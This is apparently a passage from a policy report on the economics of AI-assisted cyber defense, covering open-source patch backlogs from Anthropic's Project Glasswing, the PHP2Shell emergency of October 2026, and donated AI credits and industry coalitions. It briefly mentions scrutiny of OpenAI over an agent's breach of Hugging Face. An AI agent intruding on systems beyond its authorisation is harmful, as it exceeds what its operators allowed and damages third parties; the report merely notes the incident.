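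Many other organizations reasonably spent little on security because skilled attackers were scarce and most small targets, like the clinic in the earlier example, weren't worth their time. Suppose a parts manufacturer can pay $20,000 a year to prevent an attack that would cost it $1 million. It should decline if the chance of an attack is 0.5% a year, but buy if cheap AI attacks raise the chance to 5%.

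A manufacturer may take a long time to learn that the defense is worth buying. Murphy and Stone report that such firms tend to increase spending sharply only after an attack. If the chance of a breach is 5% a year, a manufacturer that waits for its first one will wait 20 years on average, at an expected cost of $30,000 a year compared with buying the defense. News of attacks on similar firms should shorten the wait. But security projects can take months or years, and if thousands of firms start at once, they will compete for the same few specialists. Private demand could therefore reach the right level only after much of the defenders' window has passed.

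Relying on criminals to choose other targets is riskier than it looks, because an attack can do far more damage than it earns the attacker. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread by itself among Windows computers that lacked a patch Microsoft had released two months earlier. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, while victims paid about $250,000 in ransom. An organization that no criminal would have chosen as a target could still lose its files, and its unpatched computers could spread the attack to others.

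### Protection that spreads from large platforms

Some private spending protects many people who never decided to buy it. Healey and colleagues note that when Microsoft or Google improves its security, billions of devices and people benefit at once. A cloud company can patch its own servers without waiting for each customer, which removes the installation step where trailing-edge organizations often fail. This is probably the best evidence for Dourado's argument, because small firms get better protection without recognizing the threat, hiring anyone or negotiating with their neighbors.

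Large companies sometimes improve shared code as well. Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a freely available database engine. It was fixed before public release. Some large technology companies also pay researchers to find unknown flaws in other companies' software. Both are examples of best-shot protection.

But platforms protect only what they control. Murphy and Stone point out that many organizations also run software they wrote themselves and systems set up for their own needs. Even when a fix exists, it can fail to reach everyone who needs it. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 let attackers steal sensitive data from servers that used OpenSSL, a freely available encryption library. Users of web servers and browsers could update quickly, but those who ran industrial control systems had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its product,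 and they never got a fix if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

Platforms don't always protect themselves well enough. Attackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft in 2023, and a US government review partly blamed its "inadequate" security culture. Healey and colleagues warn that weak competition can reduce a dominant company's incentive to improve security, and that attackers benefit when nearly all computers have the same flaws. A platform also has less reason to prevent losses to customers who can't easily leave.

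### Evidence that could settle the question

Neither side has measured the shortfall. Healey and colleagues describe the research on cyber market failures as "thinly developed" and mostly anecdotal. Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, complained of how little anyone knew about the gap between the risk a business would reduce for its own sake and the risk society wants it to reduce.

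The evidence that firms spend enough is just as weak. Dourado cites surveys in which executives called security a priority, but a firm can value security highly and still ignore outsiders' losses. He also cites a 2000 estimate by Kevin Soo Hoo that firms spent too much on security because it earned them a lower return than other technology. A return that counts only the firm's own savings can't show whether society would have gained from more spending.

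Dourado would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants the government to intervene. Healey and colleagues also want regulators to show a specific market failure before adding a rule, but they ask for equally careful analysis before removing one. They recommend studying each critical industry separately, because some may be overregulated while others, such as water, may need new rules and federal money. Dourado, too, makes an exception for utilities. When regulators set a utility's prices, its profits may depend more on accounting rules than on avoiding a breach, so he thinks it could well underinvest. He would call that a government failure, but the label wouldn't change the repair that customers would need if they lost water.

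Better sales data would help show who is gaining protection. Vendors could report how much of their growth comes from organizations that previously had no comparable product, and how much from large customers switching from a competitor or buying more. Small firms, hospitals and local utilities should make up a rising share of first-time buyers if private demand is spreading to the organizations that Murphy and Stone describe.

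Sales would still be a poor measure of whether these organizations had fixed anything. A more direct measure is the share of machines that still run a flawed version 14 or 30 days after a patch comes out, broken down by the size and industry of their owners. For shared code, researchers would need to compare the paid hours available for reviewing reports with the hours that incoming reports require. If security revenue keeps growing while unpatched machines and unreviewed reports pile up, the benefits of that growth are mostly private.

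Estimating the externality requires records of who bears the loss from each breach, and ideally an experiment. A government could offer free AI monitoring to a random half of 1,000 small suppliers, then compare breaches among the suppliers and among the larger firms they serve. The other half would show how many suppliers would have bought monitoring anyway. Suppose monitoring costs $10,000 per supplier and saves the supplier $6,000. If it also saves the supplier's customers $7,000, private demand is too low by this report's definition. If it saves them only $3,000, the supplier is right to decline, even though they would have benefited. Researchers would also have to check whether attacks had moved to the suppliers without monitoring, since that would make the defense look more valuable than it is.

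## Finding and fixing flaws in open-source software

Open-source software is the clearest test of whether markets supply too little AI-enabled defense, because its patches are public goods and outsiders can often see where work on them stalls. In 2026, AI made flaws in this software easy to find, but skilled people still had to check the findings, write patches and install them, and many projects had very few such people.

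### How 6,202 suspected flaws led to 75 known patches

By May 22, 2026, about a month after Anthropic's Project Glasswing began, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in software that the partners build and maintain. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed. But Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with an older Claude model. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla employs developers to work on it, so open-source software can be fixed quickly if someone pays for the work.

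Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, and the table tracks the ones the model rated as serious.

| Stage reached by May 22, 2026 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Reviewers checked it | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
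| Anthropic reported it to maintainers | 530 |
| Anthropic knew of a patch | 75 |

The 530 reports include 175 that Anthropic sent without checking them, at the maintainers' request.

Checking was the first bottleneck. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had assessed only 28% of the flaws that the model rated as serious. Of those they assessed, they rejected about 9% as false and downgraded another 28%. If the unchecked flaws held up equally well, the full list would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. A further 827 confirmed flaws were still waiting for Anthropic to report them. Free riding is a poor explanation for the checking backlog, because Anthropic was willing to pay for the work and skilled reviewers are scarce even for a well-funded buyer.

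Commercial vendors were also releasing more patches. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many as usual. This moves work to customers, who have to test and install them all.

### What a low patch rate can prove

The 75 patches amount to 14% of the 530 serious reports. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects by May 22 and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, or 6%. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, so these rates are more informative than the 0.3% found by dividing 75 by all 23,019 possible flaws.

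A new program will have a low patch rate at first, even if maintainers eventually fix every flaw it reports. Suppose it reports 100 flaws a week and maintainers patch each one exactly eight weeks later. After ten weeks, they have patched 200 of 1,000, or 20%. After 30 weeks, they have patched 73%, although each patch still takes eight weeks.

Anthropic made this point in May, when most of its reports were well within the usual 90 days. It also said that its count missed unannounced fixes and that its reports were adding work for people who already had too much to do. Of these factors, only the added work suggests a shortage.

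How recent the reports are now explains much less of the gap between reports and known patches. By November 2, Anthropic's totals had reached the 5,087 reports and 629 known patches given earlier, and the 1,596 reports from before May 22 were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those older reports, 967 of them, or 61%, would still have had no known patch.

The backlog also tripled between the two dates, from about 1,500 reports without a known patch to about 4,460. Anthropic was sending about 150 reports a week and learning of about 23 patches. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent nothing more. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, which is consistent with the growing backlog because that average can include only flaws that already have a patch.

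Some of the backlog can reasonably wait. Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked reports by May 22, and some were probably wrong. Many others concern minor flaws. If a patch would take two days and the flaw could never do much harm, a maintainer is right to leave it alone. The patch rate for serious, confirmed flaws more than 90 days old would be much better evidence of neglect than the overall rate.

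Schneier complained in June that outsiders can't easily do this sorting while the details are secret. He also found the low patch count "fishy", but the age of the reports explains much of it. His complaint about secrecy is stronger, since nobody outside could tell how many of the unpatched flaws were dangerous. Publishing the details would have put users at risk, so slow patching delays the evidence that would settle the argument. Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models, which was just as hard to verify without the data.

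### The load on maintainers

Maintainers' reported workload is more direct evidence of a shortage. According to Infosecurity Magazine, their main problem changed in spring 2026 from false reports, like those that led curl to end its cash rewards, to too many real ones, like the duplicates Torvalds complained about. In August the team behind OpenSSL, the encryption library that once contained the Heartbleed flaw, said its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from around nine.

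If each of those messages took four hours, as in the earlier curl example, the monthly work would rise from 36 hours to 280, or from about one week of one person's time to nearly two full-time jobs. The extra messages bring in no money to pay for the added work.

Duplicates waste some of this time. Christopher Robinson is also the technical head of Akrites, one of several industry coalitions that formed in 2026 to coordinate reports and fixes. He estimated that 30% of the thousands of reports Akrites received in its first two months were duplicates. A company that runs an AI scan has little reason to check whether someone else has reported the same bug, because the maintainer has to sort the duplicates. Gold Eagle, a US government program, also aims to coordinate reports and fixes.

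Robinson also estimates that between 16% and 40% of open-source projects are retired or abandoned but still in use. Better reports can't help the users of these projects if nobody reads them. Somebody would have to take over the code, or the users would have to replace it.

The GitHub and Microsoft pilot that Wolf and Cochran described on November 17 reduced the burden on maintainers by filtering thousands of raw findings down to 99 reports, about 16 for each of the six projects. All were sent privately. If there were 3,000 raw findings and each took 30 minutes to review, the unfiltered list would have taken maintainers 1,500 hours, compared with about 50 hours for the 99 reports.

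Microsoft, which owns GitHub, depends on a lot of open-source code and can justify some of the cost of filtering for its own benefit. But six projects is few compared with the 680 that had received reports from Anthropic by November, and the number of reports doesn't measure how many flaws the maintainers fixed.

### The PHP emergency of October 21

PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers. About 70% of sites whose server language is known use it, including Wikipedia and many online shops, according to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026). In October 2026, PHP's developers released patches for two critical flaws, either of which could let an outsider take control of a server without logging in.

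The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, paid for an outside audit of PHP in 2024. While fixing one of the audit's findings, a developer first noticed a deeper problem in how PHP handles memory, but nobody had found a practical way to exploit it.

The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The team worked by consensus and feared making the wrong choice. Its few experts on that part of the code also had other duties, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making and lack of resources.

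Security researchers using AI then showed how dangerous the problem was. On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under an OpenAI program. On August 11, it reported a way to take over a server through the same underlying flaw, which it had found with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. OpenAI independently reported the flaw the same day, and Wiz, another security firm, reported it on August 24. The foundation had arranged a scan with Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing the full danger. Finding flaws of this kind therefore doesn't require access to Mythos.

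The fix became the foundation's top priority, and several people worked on it full time, eventually through nights and weekends. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections that website operators could use before installing a patch. The release came 71 days after the first August reports.

On October 20, two days before the foundation's target date, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the foundation says Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, broke the agreement to keep the flaws secret. Redmond (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* that PHP's security team told users to expect patches at 14:00 UTC on October 21, or earlier if details leaked or attacks began. Cloudflare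 began blocking attacks at 3:02 UTC that morning, and the patches came out later that day.

Krebs (2026) noted in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline on October 21. Scribner reported that dozens of sites in the US, the UK and other countries were briefly unavailable while their operators installed the patches. Japanese banks also went offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Patching, rather than attacks, thus caused much of the visible disruption.

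Many operators were not ready to install the patches. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether they had it. The flaws affected versions going back to PHP 5.4, but the developers released patches for only the four most recent version series. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) notes that many servers run outdated versions. Unless another supplier adapted the patch for those versions, the servers' owners needed a larger upgrade that could break their sites.

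### What attackers managed to do

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, before the patches came out and three days before the leak, so the leak can't explain it. Elizabeth Barron, the foundation's executive director, said on October 23 that it had no evidence of successful attacks before disclosure or on patched sites, as reported in The Express Tribune's *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Neither statement rules out an early intrusion that nobody has noticed.

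Attackers became much more active after the release. By October 22, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials told reporters that none had yet worked. Germany's cybersecurity agency found the flaws harder to exploit than it had expected.

That reprieve lasted less than a week. On October 26 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added both flaws to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), which draws on servers set up to attract attackers, recorded a first successful intrusion on October 28. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported the same day that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government.

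A public patch may not be enough to protect a firewall, because the owner often has to wait for the manufacturer to include the patch in its own update, as users of industrial equipment did after Heartbleed. Even so, PHP2Shell did limited damage for a flaw of its reach. SC Media UK's headline after the first confirmed break-ins was *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

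### Who pays for PHP

At the time of the emergency, the PHP Foundation had one full-time employee, Barron, and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. Its board members are unpaid. Barron called PHP "incredibly underfunded", as the head of almost any charity might, but she also reported that proposed code changes had nearly doubled in a year while the number of contributors had not.

The PHP Foundation publishes its donations. These were the largest totals from organizations on October 23:

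| Donor | Total given | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Automattic | $762,500 | December 2021 |
| JetBrains | $476,670 | November 2021 |
| Sovereign Tech Fund | $214,115 | February 2024 |
| Linux Foundation | $183,500 | June 2026 |
| The next six organizations | $416,652 | Between 2021 and 2022 |

The ten organizations had given about $2.1 million over roughly five years. Automattic, which runs the commercial blogging service WordPress.com, and JetBrains, which sells programming tools, gave 60% of it. This partly fits Varian's prediction that one party will carry the whole burden, but almost 1,900 contributors have helped PHP.

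The PHP Foundation offers companies memberships for $12,000 to $100,000 a year. Only members get publicity and a seat on the advisory board, but the foundation can't withhold patches from non-members, so a company that only wants secure software has no need to join.

By October 23, the list showed two new large donations dated that month: $50,000 from the team at Chainguard, the company that the foundation had accused of breaking the embargo, and $12,000 from an individual, Patrick Brunner. The list gives no exact dates, so either donation may have come before the emergency. Together, they total less than the price of one top-level membership for a year. Companies may have given more later, since few can approve a large donation in two days.

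### Was PHP a market failure or a success?

Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, cites the emergency as proof that open-source projects need more money and people, and argues that corporations should provide both. He overstates the case a little by describing the maintainers as volunteers working in their free time, since the foundation pays some of them. The stalled repair in 2024 is better evidence of a public-good failure than the outages. The developers knew about the underlying problem, and many thousands of organizations would have benefited from a fix, but the team had too few experts to finish one.

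As a rough calculation, suppose an extra $500,000 could have paid for enough experts to finish the repair early, so that users received it in a routine update. Suppose also that the emergency cost each of 5 million server operators an extra hour of work at $30 an hour, or $150 million in total. The $500,000 would then have been worth spending even if it had only a 1-in-300 chance of preventing the emergency, or a 1-in-30 chance if the true cost was a tenth as large. But each operator stood to save only $30, so none had a reason to fund the work alone.

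Money might not have solved the problem, though. The foundation also blames a consensus rule that let the team put off a hard choice, and the team has since begun allowing majority decisions. Changing that rule earlier would have cost almost nothing. The delay was partly a failure of management, like Equifax's missed patch.

The argument that the private response worked rests on events from August onward. Companies found the danger, reported it and helped the maintainers for two months without a government order. Protections were ready when the secret leaked, and the patches came out within about a day. Scribner judged on October 22 that many organizations had so far avoided massive real-world harm. The companies also had their own reasons to help, since OpenAI wants to show that its models are useful to defenders, and Wiz and Cloudflare sell security. A few strong contributors protected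 a very large number of users, which is how best-shot protection is supposed to work.

This account leaves out the public and donor funding behind the preparation. A public agency funded the audit that led to the first signs of the flaw. In May, The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security. The grant helped it build a security team before the August reports, and the foundation says it couldn't otherwise have put several people on the repair full time. PHP Architect's *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks* also credits the foundation's funding for PHP's readiness. The companies' help was valuable partly because donors had already paid for people who could use it.

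The evidence therefore supports the private-response view for discovery and emergency protection, and the public-good view for ordinary repair. A company can win customers or publicity by finding a famous flaw or blocking attacks that exploit it. It gains much less from helping a committee choose among three unsatisfactory fixes for a problem that may never matter. PHP's fame also makes it an unusually favorable test, because large companies could hardly ignore a flaw in 70% of websites. A little-known library with one maintainer may get the AI-generated report without the two months of help.

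Even PHP's flaws weren't always fixed quickly. Another critical flaw became public two days after the October patches. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that PHP's developers were still preparing the fix on November 19, almost four weeks later. It is unclear from the reports whether the delay was due to a shortage of people or a difficult repair, but users were exposed to a publicly known flaw throughout.

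Robinson worries that attention will fade, as it did after Heartbleed and similar scares, which he calls "tiny little wake-up calls". The $62,000 donated in October might pay one developer for several months. Keeping that developer would require the donors to give again after news coverage of the emergency ends.

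## Defensive AI donated or pooled by companies

By the time of the PHP emergency, AI companies had promised more than $1 billion in help, mostly free or cheap use of their models, to open-source projects, utilities and other thinly staffed defenders. Other companies had formed coalitions to share findings and fixes.

### Why a company pays to protect others

A company can benefit from paying for protection that others also use. Suppose an AI company could spend $2 million checking and repairing a free software library. It would avoid $600,000 of expected losses on its own servers, earn $900,000 from users who later buy its security tools, and save $700,000 by making costly regulation less likely. These benefits total $2.2 million, so the company would do the work, although no single benefit would cover the cost. It would make the same decision whether the library's other users gained $5 million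 or $500 million.

All three motives are visible in 2026. Anthropic said that the open-source projects it scanned underpin much of its own infrastructure. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's discounts for nonprofits and scientific institutions as having both a public benefit and "for-profit value". OpenAI pledged $1 billion for cyber defense while it was under scrutiny for its agent's breach of Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (The Straits Times, 2026). It made the pledge on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates as a Critical cyber risk. The timing suggests that OpenAI was concerned about blame, but doesn't prove it.

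A company's size also matters, as in Varian's model. A cloud provider that runs the same free library for millions of customers may gain enough from repairing it to do the work alone.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI offered

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the price of its Mythos Preview model as $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover use of the model during its research preview. It also gave $4 million in cash. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of this went to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many widely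 used projects.

OpenAI's Daybreak program gives approved defenders two levels of access: ordinary models for common defensive work and specialized cyber models for more sensitive tasks. OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). It had earlier offered up to $1 million in free credits and help to states and utilities affected by attacks on US water systems.

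The main offers differ in what they provide and how long they last:

| Offer | What the company gives | To whom | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing (April) | Up to $100 million in credits | About 50 partners, then about 150 more from June | Lasts for the research preview |
| Glasswing donations | $4 million in cash | Open-source security bodies and Apache | Paid by August |
| Defender Advantage Fund (August) | $35 million in Anthropic credits | Organizations that help maintainers | A few large pilot grants first |
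| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (September) | $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support | Utilities, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and maintainers | US first; OpenAI aims for use within six months |
| OSS Scanner (October) | Free scans and suggested patches from Anthropic | Open-source projects that opt in | Periodic scans; reports may contain errors |
| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program (October) | Anthropic's models, on-site engineers and threat research | Defenders of power, water and transport systems | Starts with a small group of providers |

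### Credits, cash and staff time

A dollar of credits is worth less than a dollar of cash to most recipients. Suppose an AI company gives a town's water utility credits with a list price of $100,000. The computing costs the company $30,000, and the utility would have paid at most $10,000 for it. The company can announce a $100,000 gift, but the utility could hire a technician if it received that amount in cash.

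OpenAI's figure is especially hard to interpret. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* pointed out that the company hadn't said how large a discount the $1 billion represents or given a list price to compare it with.

Credits also add no protection if the recipient would have paid for the same use anyway. Apple, Google and Microsoft could easily have paid, but they couldn't have bought access to Mythos Preview on the open market, so admission to Glasswing was probably worth more to them than the credits.

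The cash in Glasswing equaled 4% of the promised credits. Preset, which sells software built on an Apache project, wrote that the $1.5 million gift to Apache "landed with a thud" among open-source developers. By comparison, the Linux Foundation announced in March $12.5 million in grants from a group of organizations for Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation to help maintainers.

Donated staff time comes closest to supplying what maintainers lack. The GitHub and Microsoft pilot, which Wolf and Cochran described, focused on checking findings before sending them to maintainers. Credits can make the shortage worse, because they pay for more findings but not for anyone to check them.

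Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by October 8 Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but manually reviewed only about 6,000. OSS Scanner avoids this backlog by letting maintainers receive unreviewed reports, which leaves them to do the reviewing. A project with paid developers can benefit because it learns of serious flaws sooner, but for a project with one volunteer, the reports may only add to the volunteer's own backlog.

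Even a well-run project can get little from a batch of reports. Stenberg said in November that curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed low-severity flaws.

### How much defenders have used

The initial Glasswing partners adopted Mythos Preview quickly. Within a month, most had found hundreds of serious flaws each in their own software, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic reported these results, and the partners were mostly organizations with large engineering teams.

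Use by weaker defenders is less certain. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic had offered models and technical support to more than half of US states, but this doesn't show that the states used them. About 2,000 organizations, including cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement, already had access to Daybreak when OpenAI announced the $1 billion subsidy, so their access doesn't show that the subsidy reached small utilities.

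The Next Web suggested judging the program by whether it grows from 2,000 organizations to 20,000. At that size, an equal share of the $1 billion would be $50,000 per organization, enough for many scans. But reviewing the findings can cost far more than the scan, as in Contrast Security's example, so the training and support in OpenAI's offer may matter more than the credits.

Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* noted that many utilities also need more workers who understand how to protect physical equipment from digital threats. OpenAI agrees that access is useful only with training and support. Its pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves thousands of US public bodies, combines access with hands-on help for an initial group. The hands-on help is the part of the program most likely to benefit a utility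 with no security staff, but it is also the hardest to expand quickly.

### Five coalitions and who they serve

Companies also pool their defenses. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, counted at least five major initiatives announced within about two months. Some banks had an immediate reason to join one. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, said banks had told the company that AI let them find vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix".

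| Coalition | Founder and launch | Who pays | Who benefits first | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat, May | The founders, and customers through prices | Red Hat's business customers | Club |
| Athena | Chainguard, June | Members, partly in findings and expertise | Members | Club |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation, June | The foundation and supporters, including Anthropic | Users of public code, once maintainers publish a fix | Public provider |
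| OSERA | Linux Foundation's financial-sector forum, June | Probably financial firms | Probably financial firms | Club, unless it publishes its fixes |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA, July | Members, in technology and engineering time | Anyone who can use the open tools | Public provider |

Lightwell is the largest of these efforts by announced spending, with a $5 billion commitment from IBM and Red Hat. It supplies tested fixes for the versions of open-source packages that Red Hat's customers run. A business that can't upgrade an old system may need this service and be willing to pay for it. Red Hat says it also works "upstream", with the maintainers of the original public projects.

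Athena's members include JPMorganChase, the bank BNY, Cisco and Cloudflare. They pool their findings and get protection before a public patch is available. Sometimes this protection is a "virtual patch", a rule that blocks an attack without changing the flawed software. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, told Arghire that the aim was to have the fix in place "before the vulnerability is public". Athena also coordinates disclosure to the public projects, so outsiders should benefit eventually.

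The Open Secure AI Alliance gives away tools rather than early warnings. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes NVIDIA's first contribution, a free framework that makes AI agents easier to test and audit. Microsoft is contributing MDASH, the scanning system from the GitHub pilot. NVIDIA sells the chips that many companies would use to run open models, so it also gains if defenders adopt those models. The tools are still public goods because anyone can copy them.

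A club's effect on outsiders depends on whether it adds its fixes to the public version. Suppose a club repairs its own copy of a library. If the library has 12 releases a year and adding the repair to each takes five hours, keeping the fix private takes 60 hours a year. Getting the maintainers to accept it might take 40 hours once. The members therefore save time by publishing the fix, and everyone else gets it free.

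A company that sells hardened versions of free software has less incentive to return fixes, because each one makes the free version a closer substitute for the paid one. Members also have less reason to hurry a public patch once they have their own protection. Even when the club wants to publish a fix, it may stay private if the maintainers have no time to review it.

Sharing unpatched flaws more widely raises the risk of a leak. The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard, Athena's founder, of breaking the embargo in October. If each of 24 members has an independent 1% chance of leaking a flaw before the patch comes out, the chance of at least one leak is about 21%, and with 100 members it is about 63%. A club that shares unpatched flaws should therefore be much smaller than one that shares warnings about attacks already under way.

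### The open letter of August 2026

On August 27, more than 100 companies and organizations signed an open letter calling for a "global surge" in cyber defense. *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Visa and CrowdStrike among the signatories. More than 150 had signed within a week.

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks every organization to make security an immediate priority for its leaders and to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. It recommends cheaper AI models for broad coverage and the most capable ones for the hardest problems. It also asks security companies to help infrastructure operators install tools and to measure progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. These are better measures than the number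 of flaws found or the value of credits given away.

The signatories asked AI companies for "significant funding", model access, training and hands-on support. They asked governments to fund essential services that lack staff or budget, widen trusted-access programs, improve the sharing of threat information, and penalize attackers. Several signatories have an interest in the request because they sell the tools that this public money would buy, but the services are still short of money.

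The letter set no amounts or deadlines and doesn't bind its signatories. As in Kunreuther and Heal's model, such a declaration can help firms coordinate but can't stop them from free riding. At least one signatory, OpenAI, followed with a specific pledge a week later.

### Will the help last?

The largest offers are temporary. OpenAI wants defenders to use the $1 billion within six months, or about $38 million a week until early March 2027. A short program makes sense if the defenders' window is short, and some of its benefits will last, because a flaw fixed in November stays fixed. But monitoring helps only while it continues. Suppose a utility uses $5,000 of credits a month to monitor its network, which saves the utility $40,000 a year and its customers another $50,000. When the credits end, continuing would cost the utility $60,000 a year. It would cancel, although the monitoring saves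 the utility and its customers $90,000 a year combined.

Anthropic (2026) called its October program a "long-term commitment" and acknowledged that Glasswing hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. Its new Public Benefit Fund could provide steadier money. If stockholders approve, the fund would start with 5% of Anthropic's shares, worth about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation reported in ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. But Anthropic hasn't reserved any of the fund for security, and the shares would lose value if the company did badly, which is also when it would be most likely to cut its other gifts.

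### Dependence on the supplier

Donated access can make the recipient dependent on the donor. ERP Today called Glasswing Anthropic's "most concrete enterprise moat", meaning an advantage that makes it hard for competitors to win its customers. A utility that has built its procedures around one company's model may find it expensive to switch when the subsidy ends. If thousands of utilities rely on that model, a flaw in it would expose them all at once, a risk Nagaraj and Lee analyze in banks.

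OpenAI is distributing its cyber models through more than 35 products and services that its partners run. Defenders can choose among vendors, but the products depend on OpenAI's models. The company has also published the design of its system for finding and fixing flaws so that others can adapt it.

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance want defenders to have models they can run themselves. Akamai, which joined as the alliance grew to more than 50 members, argues that defenders can't wait for "third-party closed platforms to give permission to act". According to noze's *Open Secure AI Alliance*, the founders' main example was the Hugging Face intrusion, in which closed tools blocked some of the forensic work. Open models solve that problem, but their developers can't cut off an attacker who uses them.

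### Who gets left out

Glasswing favored large organizations by design. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that for most of its 150 new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is efficient if they make widely used software, but it doesn't help secure a hospital's custom code or badly configured servers.

Early partners also faced limits on sharing what they found. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should prevent an organization from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed its policy amid pressure from lawmakers and others, who argued that the restrictions could put smaller organizations at a disadvantage. A donor's terms can keep information that could protect everyone among members.

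Defenders outside the US have waited longer for some of the help. Glasswing's June expansion covered organizations in more than 15 countries, but OpenAI's $1 billion program began in the US. On September 23, OpenAI offered Daybreak access to the government of Ukraine, whose response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. In other countries, a utility's access may depend on its government's relations with an American company.

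Anthropic's reply is that wider access to the model could also help attackers. In June, when it had about 200 partners, it said that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced cyber tools. By August it had a partial solution. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and give the user only a result, such as a suggested patch. An attacker can't easily steer a model that accepts no direct instructions, so Anthropic can serve more customers with less vetting. It first offered scans of this kind to companies on its Enterprise plan, which pay the normal price for usage.

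### What a seller chooses to subsidize

A seller's self-interest can direct subsidies to organizations that would never have paid for the product, which is where subsidies add the most protection. OpenAI loses no sales by giving credits to a utility that would never have bought them, but it would lose revenue by giving the same credits to a large bank.

Commercial motives influence what kind of defense an AI company gives a utility. The company gains future customers when a utility learns to scan code with its models, but gains little when the utility replaces an obsolete controller, tests its backups or hires a technician. Suppose $50,000 of donated AI credits would prevent $20,000 of expected losses, and a $50,000 controller would prevent $200,000. The utility will accept the credits because they are free, and the old controller will stay in service.

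## Government funding and public provision

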